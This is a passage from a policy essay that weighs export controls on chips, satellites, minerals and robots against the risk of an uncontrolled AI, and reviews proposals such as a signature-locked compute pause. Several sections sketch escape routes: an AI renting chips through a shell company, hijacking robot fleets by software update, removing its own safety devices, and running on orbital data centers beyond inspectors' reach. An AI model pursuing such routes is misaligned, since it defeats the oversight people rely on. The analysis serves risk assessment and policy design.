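Nor would the November rule catch an AI that rented chips for itself. It applies above about 760 H200s, while the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require owners to declare anything above 16 H100s. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s. A cluster of 760 H200s would provide that many in

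2,800,000 ÷ (760 × 24) ≈ 154 days,

so a Chinese company could rent enough to train a similar model in about five months without a license. An AI renting through a shell company in Delaware wouldn't need one at any size.

For keeping AI under control, the records that export controls produce may be more useful than the ban itself. Licenses, customer checks and monthly reports tell the government where some of the chips are, which is a start on the register that Barnett wants. But strict limits also push buyers toward smugglers, who keep no records, and toward Huawei chips, whose sales are not reported to Washington. This is where the goals of competing with China and preventing loss of control conflict most. Stopping Chinese companies from renting processors in Malaysia makes sense for competition, but those processors are among the easier ones to deal with if an AI gets out of control, since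 they sit in a known building and an operator can cut off the customer in minutes. A Chinese company that replaces them with Huawei chips at home has moved its compute out of Washington's reach.

The case that equipment controls reduce the risk is stronger, because they directly slow the growth of a second supply chain and help keep chip production concentrated, as Barnett recommends. They also give China a strong reason to build its own lithography machines. If China succeeds, American and Dutch officials will lose their influence over a large part of the world's future chip production, and any later treaty will depend even more on Beijing's consent.

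Supporters of the controls hope that a lead over China will also give American developers time to be careful. A company that is a year ahead of its Chinese competitors could spend six months on safety testing and stay ahead of them. But it would have to choose to use the time that way, and it has American competitors too. OpenAI would still have to worry that Anthropic or Google might overtake it during those six months, and export controls do not slow either of them.

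## Restricting satellites, raw materials and robots

The American chip controls are only four years old. Controls on rockets and satellites are much older, and in 2014 the United States undid part of them after its officials concluded that they were too broad. They illustrate the harm a restriction can do and how hard that harm is to measure. China's controls on raw materials and the American limits on foreign robots are newer, and both were still changing in December 2026.

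### Why a space rocket counts as a missile

A rocket that puts a satellite in orbit needs nearly everything a long-range missile needs, including powerful engines, light tanks, stages that separate cleanly and precise guidance. The speeds are also close, since a missile has to be moving at about 7.2 kilometers per second when its engines stop to hit a target 10,000 kilometers away, and a satellite in low orbit moves at about 7.8. The missile also needs a heat shield to protect its warhead as it falls through the atmosphere, but a country with a working space launcher has already done most of the engineering. The Soviet rocket that launched Sputnik in 1957 was a modified intercontinental missile.

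The Missile Technology Control Regime, which the G7 countries set up in 1987, is an informal agreement to limit the spread of such rockets. Its 35 members enforce a common list of controlled exports through their own laws, and they face no penalty under the agreement for ignoring it. The strictest category covers any rocket or drone that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometers. The founders chose 500 kilograms as the rough weight of a simple nuclear warhead. Members are supposed to refuse nearly all exports of these systems, and never to export the factories that make them. They decide case by case whether to export a second category of parts, materials and smaller systems.

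Ordinary commercial launchers fall into the strict category. Starship can carry 150 tonnes, which is 300 times the payload threshold. SpaceX can still sell launches to foreign customers, because they send their satellites to the United States and never receive the rocket.

India's experience suggests that the regime delays countries more than it stops them. In 1991 the Indian space agency ordered liquid-hydrogen engines and the technology to make them from the Soviet agency Glavkosmos. The United States imposed sanctions on both agencies in 1992, and Russia eventually supplied finished engines without the technology. India didn't fly its own hydrogen engine successfully until January 2014. The delay probably did little for security, because liquid hydrogen boils off too quickly for a missile that has to stand ready, and India had meanwhile developed long-range missiles that use solid fuel.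 India joined the regime in 2016.

### American satellites as munitions

American worry about satellites began in February 1996, when a Chinese Long March rocket carrying a communications satellite from the American company Space Systems/Loral crashed seconds after liftoff. Loral's engineers took part in an accident review that dealt with the rocket's guidance, and the company sent findings to China without a license. Members of Congress feared that the findings would also make Chinese missiles more reliable. Loral later settled the government's charges for $20 million.

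Congress responded by moving commercial communications satellites and their parts from the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods to the State Department's munitions list, effective March 1999. Television satellites then came under the same export rules as fighter jets. Manufacturers needed approval even for technical conversations with a customer in an allied country, and a foreign satellite with one controlled American part needed US government permission to launch on a Chinese rocket. Bigelow Aerospace, an American maker of inflatable space modules, complained that it had to guard an aluminum stand in Russia around the clock because the stand counted as a munition.

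American manufacturers then lost a large share of the world market, but the usual figures for the loss differ. In one comparison, their share fell from 83 percent before the change to 50 percent afterward, and in another, from 73 percent in 1995 to 25 percent in 2005. The second comparison starts four years before the rules took effect, so the rules can't explain all of that decline.

In a 2007 survey by the Commerce Department and the Air Force Research Laboratory, companies blamed export rules for about $2.35 billion in lost foreign sales between 2003 and 2006, or nearly $600 million a year. In a larger Commerce survey in 2014, companies' reported losses between 2009 and 2012 totaled roughly $1 billion to $2 billion. The Aerospace Industries Association, a trade group, claimed far more, about $21 billion between 1999 and 2009. A figure that large is hard to reach without blaming the rules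 for most of the lost market share.

The surveys' estimates of lost sales could be too low or too high. A company may never hear about an order from a customer who ruled out American suppliers at the start, but the companies that responded also wanted looser rules, which gave them a reason to overstate their losses. Both surveys relied on the companies' own judgment of why a sale fell through.

Other causes clearly contributed. The telecommunications bust of the early 2000s eliminated many satellite orders just after the rules changed, and European manufacturers were improving with help from their governments. American builders later won back many orders while the munitions rules were still in force, which suggests the rules were not the main obstacle. The rules probably burdened small parts suppliers most, because they couldn't afford a department of export lawyers.

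The French company Alcatel responded to the restrictions by building satellites that it advertised as free of controlled American parts. China launched several of them, beginning in 2005. Alcatel's claim later came into doubt because the American supplier Aeroflex had sold controlled electronics without the proper licenses. Aeroflex settled with the State Department for $8 million in 2013. China was also learning to build its own communications satellites, and it sold them to Nigeria and Venezuela. The law kept American satellites off Chinese rockets, but nobody has shown publicly how much this slowed Chinese missile development.

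In 2012 the Defense and State Departments reported that most commercial communications satellites could return to the Commerce Department's export control list without harming national security. Congress allowed the change in January 2013, and most of it took effect in November 2014. The ban on exports to China stayed. American space companies have grown a great deal since then, but mostly because of reusable rockets and Starlink, so their growth is poor evidence of how much the old rules had hurt them.

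The United States has since relaxed its rules further. In October 2024 the Commerce Department dropped license requirements for some spacecraft and parts going to Australia, Canada and Britain, and reduced them for dozens of other friendly countries. In January 2025 the White House told officials to consider even the missile regime's most restricted exports case by case for trusted partners. That September, the State Department began to treat large drones such as the MQ-9 Reaper as aircraft rather than missiles for export purposes, which removed the presumption against selling them. China, which never joined the regime, had been selling armed drones to countries that the United States had refused to supply.

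These rules would hardly restrict an uncontrolled AI in the computers of an American satellite company. Under American law, launching an object into space is not an export, so a company can launch an orbital data center from Texas without an export license. The rules on technical data depend on a person's nationality, so showing a rocket design to a foreign engineer in a Texas office counts as an export, but letting the company's own AI read the same file on an American server does not.

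The missile regime may help in a way its founders didn't intend, because slowing the spread of launch technology limits the number of sites where inspectors would have to count chips before they went into orbit. Easier exports to allies weaken that advantage slightly, though the allies would probably admit inspectors.

### China's controls on minerals and magnets

Gallium and germanium go into radar, infrared lenses, fast electronics and the solar cells of many satellites. Companies recover gallium while refining aluminum ore, and germanium mostly from zinc smelting and coal ash. Few refineries outside China recover either metal, because the quantities are small and Chinese producers have charged low prices. The US Geological Survey estimates that China makes 99 percent of the world's newly produced low-purity gallium (cited in The Straits Times, *China extends pause on US minerals ban to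 maintain truce*, 2026).

Rare earths are 17 metals, several of which go into the strong magnets in electric motors. They aren't especially scarce, but separating them is difficult and polluting. China refines more than 90 percent of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Exame's *China dá mais dois meses de trégua aos EUA na disputa* (2026) puts the figure at about 70 percent, which is closer to the usual estimates for mining.

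Beijing built up its controls in steps, each soon after an American or allied one.

| Period | American step | Chinese step |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | Controls on AI chips and chipmaking machines, with Dutch and Japanese support | Licenses for gallium and germanium |
| December 2024 | More controls on chipmaking machines and memory | A day later, a ban on selling gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States |
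| April 2025 | Tariffs on most of the world | Two days later, licenses for seven rare earths |
| September–October 2025 | Extension of the export blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed firms | Ten days later, controls on five more rare earths and on foreign goods that contain Chinese ones |

Bloomberg's report in The Straits Times describes China's December 2024 ban as retaliation for the chip controls, and the timing is hard to explain otherwise. Still, Chinese officials usually cite national security, and the order of events doesn't prove that each step caused the next. In its October 2025 rules, China borrowed an American method. It claimed authority over products that foreign factories make with Chinese rare earths, just as the United States does over chips that foreign factories make with American technology. It also planned special reviews for rare earths that would go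 into advanced chips or into AI with possible military uses.

Trump responded to the October rules by threatening an additional 100 percent tariff. He and Xi Jinping then met in South Korea and agreed to a one-year pause. The United States shelved the tariff and the blacklist extension, while China suspended the October rules and the ban aimed at American buyers. NDTV Profit's *US Chip Curbs Force Xi To Weigh Response Before Trump Summit* describes this as a tacit bargain in which Washington holds off on new technology restrictions and China keeps exporting the minerals.

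The bargain barely survived the American rule on rented chips in November 2026. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, then extended the suspension of its minerals ban by two months, and the old licensing system stayed in place throughout.

| Chinese control | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Licenses for gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite | In force |
| Licenses for the first seven rare earths | In force |
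| Ban on dual-use exports to American military users | In force |
| Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the United States | Suspended until January 27, 2027 |
| October 2025 rare-earth controls | Suspended until January 10, 2027 |

If the suspended ban returned, China would refuse those exports to the United States "in principle", according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026), and would examine graphite buyers more closely. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, said in Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that Beijing had paused its US-specific restrictions but kept its control regime.

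### What the mineral controls cost

Prices outside China rose sharply. The price of antimony more than tripled during 2024, to around $40,000 a tonne. Germanium's price also more than tripled between early 2023 and September 2025, to nearly $5,000 a kilogram. After China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths in April 2025, the European price of dysprosium, which helps magnets withstand heat, roughly tripled within a month.

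The effect on production was sudden but short. Chinese magnet exports in May 2025 were 74 percent lower than a year earlier because exporters were waiting for licenses. Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week for lack of magnets, and Suzuki stopped making its Swift in Japan for several days. By August, Chinese magnet exports were higher than a year earlier.

The direct cost to a whole economy looks tiny. The US Geological Survey estimated in 2024 that a complete Chinese ban on gallium and germanium would cut American output by $3.4 billion, or about 0.01 percent. Such a small figure can mislead, because a factory that lacks one cheap magnet can't finish the car. China can also get results without doing much damage. Its rare-earth controls helped make the United States back down in 2025, and American officials were still complaining a year later that magnets arrived too slowly, according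 to NDTV Profit.

Traders found ways around the 2024 ban. Between December 2024 and April 2025, the United States imported 3,834 tonnes of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico, more than in nearly the previous three years. Neither country mines much antimony, and much of this material probably came from China.

The controls also reduce China's future market. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy a stake in MP Materials, which runs the main American rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price for two magnet metals of almost twice the market price. The controls therefore cost the United States money too, since taxpayers will cover the difference if Chinese prices stay low.

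In 2026 BIS also began requiring licenses to export tungsten scrap and shredded lithium batteries from the United States, according to the law firm Thompson Hine (2026). China had started requiring licenses for tungsten exports in February 2025, which made American scrap worth keeping at home, and both countries now have a reason to stockpile materials the other might withhold.

An uncontrolled AI that relied on robots would need magnets for their electric motors. In April 2025 Musk said that the magnet shortage had affected Tesla's Optimus humanoid, and that China wanted assurances that the magnets would not go into weapons. The quantity needed was not the problem. If each humanoid needs 3 kilograms of magnets, a million need 3,000 tonnes, less than China exports in an ordinary month. A hundred million would need 300,000 tonnes, probably more than the world makes in a year. Magnet supply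 would therefore constrain an industrial explosion but not a modest robot workforce.

China's export controls on magnets wouldn't limit robot production in China, where most humanoids are made, because those magnets never cross a border. For buyers abroad, the license depends on whether they work for a foreign military, and a civilian robot company could pass that test even if an AI had taken over its management. For people trying to contain an AI, the most useful side effect of the controls would be a record of who is buying large numbers of magnets. Chinese licenses will cover less of the trade as new mines and refineries open in other countries.

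### A software update away

The robot proposals come closer to the problem of an uncontrolled AI. Michael Vermeer, who led RAND's study of extinction scenarios, also led a shorter study of what would happen if someone hijacked large numbers of robots. In that study, *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn that millions of robots may be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". Their count of robots covers self-driving vehicles, drones and autonomous mobile robots, such as those that carry goods around warehouses. The possible attackers they list range from stalkers and terrorist groups to hostile states and a "rogue AGI agent", meaning an uncontrolled AI that can do any intellectual task a person can.

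Many robots share the same software, so a single weakness can put an enormous number of them at risk. An attacker who found it could send all of them new instructions, and a capable AI on board would let each robot work out the details alone. In RAND's worst example, robots and drones carry explosives to the oil and gas tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach while hijacked trucks block the roads. The attack would endanger about a million people and disrupt a third of American container capacity. Repairs might take longer than today, because robots would have replaced many of the people who knew how to do the work.

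RAND attaches no probability to this scenario. Its first half has partial precedents in ordinary hacking. The second half requires robots that can do complicated physical tasks without help, which few could in 2026.

Vermeer and colleagues propose three layers of remedies. Manufacturers should first design robots that fail safely, for example by moving to the side of the road and waiting, and then secure the hardware and software against tampering. The last layer is law, including liability for manufacturers, compulsory standards and bans on the most dangerous uses. The study suggests several specific rules, each of which would make a robot less useful in some way.

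| Rule | Effect on a hijacker | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Use only narrow, task-specific AI to control robots | The robot can't improvise a new task | Buyers lose the flexibility they wanted |
| Install updates only by cable at approved charging stations | Nobody can rewrite a whole fleet by radio | Urgent repairs wait until each robot docks |
| Limit speed, strength and range of motion | The robot does less damage | It also does less work |
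| Fit only the computing power that the task needs | A large model can't run on the robot | The robot is harder to upgrade |
| Give authorized people an encrypted override | They can redirect a hijacked robot | Attackers have one more channel to break into |

The limits on strength, speed and computing power follow from a principle in computer security called least functionality. A system should have only the functions its job requires, so that a hijacker can do less with it. A hacked humanoid robot could do more harm than a hacked robot vacuum cleaner, for example, because it has hands. RAND therefore prefers specialized robots to general ones, and would make manufacturers justify each added ability.

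The study finds few, if any, comprehensive restrictions that governments could adopt without regret, because the same abilities make a robot both useful and dangerous. A robot that can lift an elderly patient out of bed is strong enough to hurt one. RAND's clearest candidate for a ban in every civilian setting is a generally capable robot with weapons, which few legitimate customers need. For most other robots, RAND would make the rules depend on where they are used, so a cleaning robot could work in an ordinary office but not in a military command center. The study doesn't estimate the cost of these restrictions in dollars.

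Bans would also be hard to enforce. Companies might comply with the wording of a definition while defeating its purpose, and inspectors couldn't open up millions of machines. Vermeer and colleagues want governments to start early, while designs are still easy to change.

The override in the last row involves the hardest trade-off. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson point out that people may have to visit warehouses, hospitals and private homes to shut down a robot fleet that has no network connection. A permanent connection would make shutdown much faster but create security and privacy risks. They also worry that a robot with capable hands could remove a safety device from its own body. The three are founding a laboratory to study such dangers, so they have an interest in the subject, but the dilemma is real. A physical switch on each robot seems safer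 against an AI that is good at hacking than a universal radio command, even though it's slower.

RAND's remedies would mainly limit the damage that hijacked robots could do, and would do less to keep an AI dependent on human labor. If Drexler is right that specialized machines are the efficient way to automate a factory, a rule favoring specialized robots would still permit a plant that runs almost without people. But specialized machines are poor at unexpected repairs, so people would still be needed for some of the work that an AI on its own would find hardest. RAND also mentions a possible ban on fully automated operations that make, assemble and deliver hazardous materials. A similar rule for chip plants or robot factories would directly preserve the need for human labor, but it would also forbid the full automation that their owners are trying to achieve.

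### The American ban on foreign robots

American law has so far focused on where a robot comes from. In July 2026 the FCC (2026), which approves most electronic devices before they go on sale, added foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment that threatens national security. The FCC can't approve new equipment on the list. The category covers networked mobile robots that weigh more than 4.4 pounds and navigate on their own at least part of the time, according to Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026). It includes humanoids and robot dogs, but not the fixed robot arms that do much of the work in factories.

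The security agencies behind the decision cited spying, dependence on foreign suppliers, and the danger that somebody could "remotely commandeer the robots". RAND shares the last concern. But the ban covers only new models. People can keep the robots they have, and shops can go on importing and selling previously approved models, according to an FCC fact sheet (2026). Security Affairs' *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks* reports that those robots may also receive software updates until at least January 1, 2029. The FCC allowed updates because cutting them off would leave known flaws open to attackers, but updates are also the channel that RAND worries about.

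The ban will probably have little effect on China's robot makers. *U.S. bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (Chan, 2026) quotes an analyst at the investment research firm Morningstar who expects no material effect on Chinese development, given the size of the home market and the opportunities in other countries. The ban protects American robot makers from cheaper rivals, so American customers are likely to pay more. No public estimate of that cost has appeared, and the ban is too recent for sales figures to show it.

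The restrictions caused an early problem for the chip industry. Intel moves materials around its plants with foreign-made automated vehicles, a type it has used for about two decades, and it says it can't buy them from an American supplier. The vehicles were already approved, but any change to their hardware would have required new approval. In October the FCC gave Intel a one-year waiver, the first of its kind for robots, according to Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026). Without the waiver, the restrictions, which were meant to protect American supply chains, could have disrupted American chip production.

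Foreign companies can also apply for an exemption if they disclose their ownership and suppliers and commit to a plan to manufacture in the United States. Steptoe's *FCC Conditional Approvals For Advanced Robots Show A Path Forward For Manufacturers* (2026) reports that the first two exemptions went to Husqvarna, a Swedish maker of robotic lawn mowers, and ANSCER Robotics, an Indian maker of warehouse robots.

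The GUARD Act, a House bill, would have security agencies review humanoid and four-legged robots from China and other adversaries and put the risky ones on the Covered List. John Moolenaar, one of its sponsors, argues that subsidized Chinese robots could bankrupt American manufacturers, according to Ripon Advance's *GUARD Act offered by Moolenaar, Obernolte targets robot imports* (2026). The FCC's decision already goes further in one respect, covering new robots from every foreign country.

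Two other proposals cover the federal government's own robots, which the FCC ban doesn't apply to. The American Security Robotics Act, which senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Schumer introduced in March 2026, would stop federal agencies from buying or operating ground robots from adversary countries. Chen's *US eyes ban on Chinese humanoid robots as US-China tech rivalry intensifies* reports that the House has also passed a defense bill with a narrower ban for the Pentagon. House and Senate negotiators were still working on the final bill in late 2026, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*.

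These measures would make it harder for a Chinese company or spy agency to misuse robots in the United States. But an uncontrolled AI could hack American robots as well as Chinese ones, and neither the ban nor the bills limit what an American robot can do or which AI may run it. The exemptions also reward companies for building robots in the United States. That makes sense if the danger is dependence on China, but it would also give an AI that escaped from an American laboratory more robot factories nearby.

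## Weighing a restriction against its economic value

By the industry's own estimates, the old American satellite rules cost between a few hundred million and two billion dollars a year in lost sales, and nobody has shown publicly how much they improved security. The benefit of restrictions against an uncontrolled AI is even harder to measure, because the event they would have to prevent has never happened. A short calculation can still show how effective a restriction must be to justify its economic cost.

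### A simple test

A restriction pays when

fall in the probability of catastrophe × loss avoided > cost of the restriction.

Suppose a restriction costs $20 billion and the catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, a little less than the world produces in a year. The restriction breaks even if it lowers the probability by

$20 billion ÷ $100 trillion = 0.0002, or 0.02 percentage points,

for example from 5 percent to 4.98 percent.

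If leakage through smuggling, substitutes and uncontrolled suppliers cancels 80 percent of a restriction's intended effect, officials who need an effect of 0.02 percentage points have to design the restriction to achieve 0.02 ÷ 0.2 = 0.1 percentage points.

Both numbers look easy to reach, which is a reason for suspicion, because almost any restriction seems to pass the test if the loss is large enough. The test is harder to pass when the restriction costs more. One that cost 1 percent of the world's yearly output, or about $1.1 trillion, would need to lower the risk by 1.1 percentage points, or by 5.5 points with the same leakage.

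### The fall in risk

Nobody has measured how much any restriction lowers the risk, and it's hard to see how anyone could. Insurers can compare houses with and without sprinklers because many houses have burned down. For loss of control there are only opinions, and they differ widely. In a 2022 survey, machine learning researchers put the chance that AI kills everyone at 5 to 10 percent on average, according to Vitalik Buterin's *My techno-optimism* (2023). The gap between those two figures is 250 times the reduction in risk needed to justify the $20 billion restriction.

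The effect could also be negative. Chip controls may push Chinese companies toward domestic processors that no American register covers, and a badly designed pause may end in a sudden jump in capabilities. Suppose officials see a 60 percent chance that a rule lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points and a 40 percent chance that it raises the risk by the same amount. The expected fall is

(0.6 × 0.1) − (0.4 × 0.1) = 0.02 percentage points,

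which only just justifies $20 billion. If the odds were even, the rule wouldn't be worth a dollar. For small restrictions, then, whether the rule helps at all matters more than whether the catastrophe would cost $100 trillion or $600 trillion.

### The price of extinction

The $600 trillion comes from Richard Posner, an American judge who applied this kind of test to a particle collider on Long Island, the RHIC. A few people had worried that it might destroy the Earth. Posner valued the collider's research at $2.1 billion and its construction and operation at $1.7 billion. He took the chance of catastrophe to be 1 in 10 million per year for ten years, or 1 in a million altogether, and priced extinction at $600 trillion, which discounting reduced to $500 trillion. The net benefit was therefore

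$2.1 billion − $1.7 billion − ($500 trillion ÷ 1,000,000) = −$0.1 billion,

so the collider failed.

*The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of such lawsuits, objects that Posner's research benefit was "plucked 'out of the air'" and that his price of $50,000 per human life rests on layers of assumption. It suggests $35,000 is an equally plausible guess. With that change alone, the expected loss falls to $0.35 billion and the collider passes the cost-benefit test by $50 million. Posner got his low price from what people pay to avoid very small risks of death. Workers tend to value their own lives at around $5 million, a hundred times his figure.

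At $50,000 per life, $600 trillion is the value of 12 billion lives, about twice the world's population when Posner wrote. The value chosen per life changes the threshold for justifying a $20 billion restriction by a factor of hundreds.

| Assumed loss | Fall needed without leakage | Fall needed with 80% leakage |
|---|---|---|
| $100 trillion | 0.02 percentage points | 0.1 percentage points |
| $600 trillion (Posner) | 0.0033 | 0.017 |
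| $60,000 trillion (12 billion lives at $5 million) | 0.000033 | 0.00017 |

The physicist Adrian Kent points out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that a cost-benefit argument can show that a risk is worth taking, but not that it is negligible.

Growiec and Prettner (2025) avoid pricing individual lives in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They model a benevolent planner who can accept an AI takeover that brings much faster growth but might end in human extinction. In their baseline, the planner would pay a great deal to prevent extinction, and might not develop such AI at all if the risk couldn't be reduced to zero. This is because extra wealth matters less and less to people who are already rich. If well-being has a ceiling, no amount of growth can make up for a substantial chance of extinction. Without a ceiling, the planner may accept a much larger risk, but would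 still pay a lot to reduce it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gets a very different answer by counting years of life. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If launching it kills everyone with probability *x*, the launch still raises average life expectancy when

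(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent. When Bostrom also lets safety research reduce the danger over time, the best delay is usually somewhere between nothing and several years, though a very high starting risk can justify more.

This calculation leaves out everyone who hasn't been born. Bostrom's earlier work showed that if future generations count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile for a small gain in safety. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he said he would not argue that considering only existing people is the right standard. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances (*Full speed ahead*).

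Growiec and Prettner's planner might refuse a launch that is worthwhile by Bostrom's calculation. Better engineering data wouldn't settle which is right, because the dispute is partly about whether a person's thousandth year of life is worth as much as their fortieth, and partly about whose interests count.

### What broad limits would delay

The $20 billion in the example covers lost sales and compliance costs. A broad limit on chips, robots or materials would also delay benefits to people who have never bought any of them.

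Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes the case with a chart of life expectancy over the past century. Both world wars are visible as dips, but the gains from better food, sanitation and medicine are much larger. He is wary of slowing even a single sector, because sectors depend on each other. Drug researchers need computers, for example, and hospitals need electricity.

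Bostrom puts the number of deaths from disease, aging and other causes at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. Suppose advanced AI would prevent all of them, and a restriction delays it by a year. Counting only people now alive, and valuing every life equally, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least

62 million ÷ 8.3 billion ≈ 0.75 percentage points.

The price of a life cancels out, so Posner's problem disappears. But the assumption about medicine is extreme. If the delayed technology would have prevented one death in a hundred, the hurdle falls to 0.0075 percentage points, and it falls further if future generations count. Few of the restrictions under discussion would delay medicine as a whole by close to a year.

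Limits on materials would do the most harm in energy. Solar panels and batteries have become cheap through decades of deliberate work, and better ones depend on the same research that might improve a robot's motor. Buterin cites studies suggesting that climate change could cause 100 million additional deaths by the end of the century. A materials rule that slowed the replacement of coal would add to that number, and the added deaths would be easy to overlook because no one could trace any one of them to the rule.

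The forgone income could be larger. Growiec and Prettner expect that if machines could do all human work, output might grow by 20 to 30 percent a year, the historical growth rate of computing hardware. If the world economy grew by 20 percent instead of 3, the difference in the first year would be about $19 trillion. For a potential loss of $100 trillion, a one-year delay would then need to lower the risk by 19 percentage points to pass the test. But in an economy growing that fast, the potential loss would soon far exceed $100 trillion. Such an economy would also be close to the industrial explosion that makes an uncontrolled AI dangerous, so the same growth would bring both the largest benefits and the largest danger. Growiec and Prettner still conclude that the world spends too little on AI safety.

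### Keeping the ability to halt AI

One group of researchers wants governments to preserve the ability to halt AI, whether or not they ever use it. Barnett argues that a government can lift a restriction it doesn't need but may never recover control of chips that have spread.

The economic attraction is that an unused option costs little. Suppose it costs $20 billion to keep a halt available, there is a 1 in 50 chance that governments will use it, and using it costs $2 trillion. The expected cost is

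$20 billion + ($2 trillion ÷ 50) = $60 billion,

so a fall of 0.06 percentage points would justify it. A permanent limit that cost the same $2 trillion would need 2 percentage points. The saving depends on governments recognizing the right moment. A false alarm would cost $2 trillion and make them slower to act on the next warning.

Buterin, for all his enthusiasm about technology, proposes such an option. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, wants governments to be able to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years at a critical point. He thinks a year of emergency effort could easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work. His most developed version would work as follows:

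- Manufacturers add a tamper-resistant security chip to industrial AI hardware, but not to consumer computers.
- The hardware runs only if it receives three digital signatures every week, one from each of three international bodies, at least one of which has no military ties.
- The same signatures work for every device, so nobody can authorize one machine without authorizing all of them.
- Inspectors check the hardware at random.

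The third rule is the most original. Buterin thinks militaries are the most likely source of an AI disaster, and governments usually exempt their own militaries from safety laws. With shared signatures, an army's data center would stop along with everyone else's. He contrasts this with export controls, which are based on the assumption that one side can be trusted and the other can't.

The scheme would work on chips that nobody can reach, an advantage Buterin doesn't mention. A satellite that stopped receiving valid signatures would shut down its own processors.

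Cutting the available computing power by 99 percent would not eliminate an AI that had already escaped. If 100,000 chips could run 12,500 copies of it, 125 would remain. Buterin claims only that a tenfold or hundredfold cut could decide a fast contest between a runaway AI and the people trying to stop it. Chips sold before the rule took effect would have no lock, and neither would chips from a country that refused to join. Each of the three bodies could also halt much of the world's AI by accident, or threaten to withhold its signature in a political dispute. Buterin admits that the plan would only delay the danger, since he expects that what takes a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

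### Developing protection before danger

The time gained by a restriction would be more useful if people had technologies to build during it that reduce the risk. In 2002, Bostrom proposed that societies should slow the technologies that increase the risk of catastrophe and speed up the ones that reduce it, especially those that protect against other technologies. This principle is now called differential technological development.

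The principle is persuasive because it doesn't require anyone to ban a technology forever. Suppose that a cheap way to engineer viruses and a fast way to make vaccines will both exist by 2040. If the vaccine method arrives in 2030 and the virus method in 2040, people will have a defense ready. If the order is reversed, they will be exposed for ten years, even though both methods exist by 2040 in either case.

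Buterin's version, defensive acceleration or "d/acc", focuses mostly on speeding up protection. He also wants the protection to be decentralized, because he fears that a central authority set up to keep people safe could become a danger itself. Examples would include air filters, sewage monitoring, vaccine designs that any hospital could use, and software that programmers can mathematically prove is secure.

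He applies this to AI by asking how it would take over. It might hack computers, release a plague or manipulate people, and each route has its own defenses. These defenses are worth building even if no AI ever escapes, since criminals and viruses already exist. But they do little about industrial growth, because none of them would stop an AI from lawfully buying chips, ordering robots and expanding its factories.

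It is also difficult to sort technologies into protective and dangerous ones. An AI chip can run a program that finds flaws in a power company's software, which helps either the company or an attacker, depending on who gets the results first. Industrial technologies are harder to sort than vaccines. A robot that can rebuild a bombed hospital can also build a data center, so the principle gives little guidance on whether to speed up its development.

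Critics in AI safety told Buterin that defense would come too late if superintelligence was only a few years away, and he found this the most compelling objection to his first essay. His answer includes a hardware pause and legal liability. He would make users, and in some cases the companies that develop or sell AI, pay for the harm it causes. He also suggests making owners liable for equipment that an AI takes over. Warehouse companies would then have a financial reason to secure their robots, and satellite operators to protect their command systems. Liability can adapt to new technology because courts assess the damage rather than consult a list of chips. It works poorly for catastrophes, because no company could pay for the damage and the courts might not survive.

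### Building faster than rivals

A third camp argues that restraint is dangerous when rivals don't share it. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on LessWrong, holds that because AI is so powerful, the United States and its allies must not slow their defenses while adversaries speed up their weapons, and that the West should keep control over the technology's direction. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has proposed that the United States race to a decisive lead and then, as Buterin describes the plan, all but force China to accept limits on its computing.

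The argument is strong against any restriction that a single country adopts. Since nearly all humanoid robots come from China, an American cap on their production would have leakage close to 100 percent. It would barely change the number of robots an AI could hijack, yet Americans would bear the whole cost. A country that fell behind might also lose its influence over any later agreement. Buterin dislikes the race but accepts part of this argument. He thinks that in a free world, whoever finds deniable ways to keep advancing will get ahead, so slowing technology can't last forever as a strategy.

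The main reply comes from the chapter *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* in Aguirre's *Keep The Future Human*, which describes four ways a race to advanced AI could end. An agreement or an outside force may stop it, one side may win and stop the others, the racers may destroy each other's ability to continue, or several of them may reach superintelligence at about the same time. To win, one side must finish first and also prevent everyone else from finishing. Rival governments can foresee this, so they would have strong reasons to sabotage the leader's training runs or chip plants before it finishes. If nobody stops, the racers cut corners on safety and lose control to the AI.

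Aguirre concludes that without an agreement, the race ends in catastrophic conflict or in victory for AI. That goes too far, because governments sometimes tolerate a rival's progress even when it frightens them. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union after the first Soviet atomic test in 1949. But his point about winning is sound, and supporters of a race rarely explain how the winner would stop a nuclear-armed rival without a war.

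The competition argument is also mostly about the danger from China rather than from an uncontrolled AI. More American factories and data centers would help the United States against China, but they would also be within reach of an AI that escaped from an American laboratory. A country could reasonably accept the added risk if it feared its rival more than its own laboratories, but it should still weigh that risk against the benefit.

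### Resilience instead of restriction

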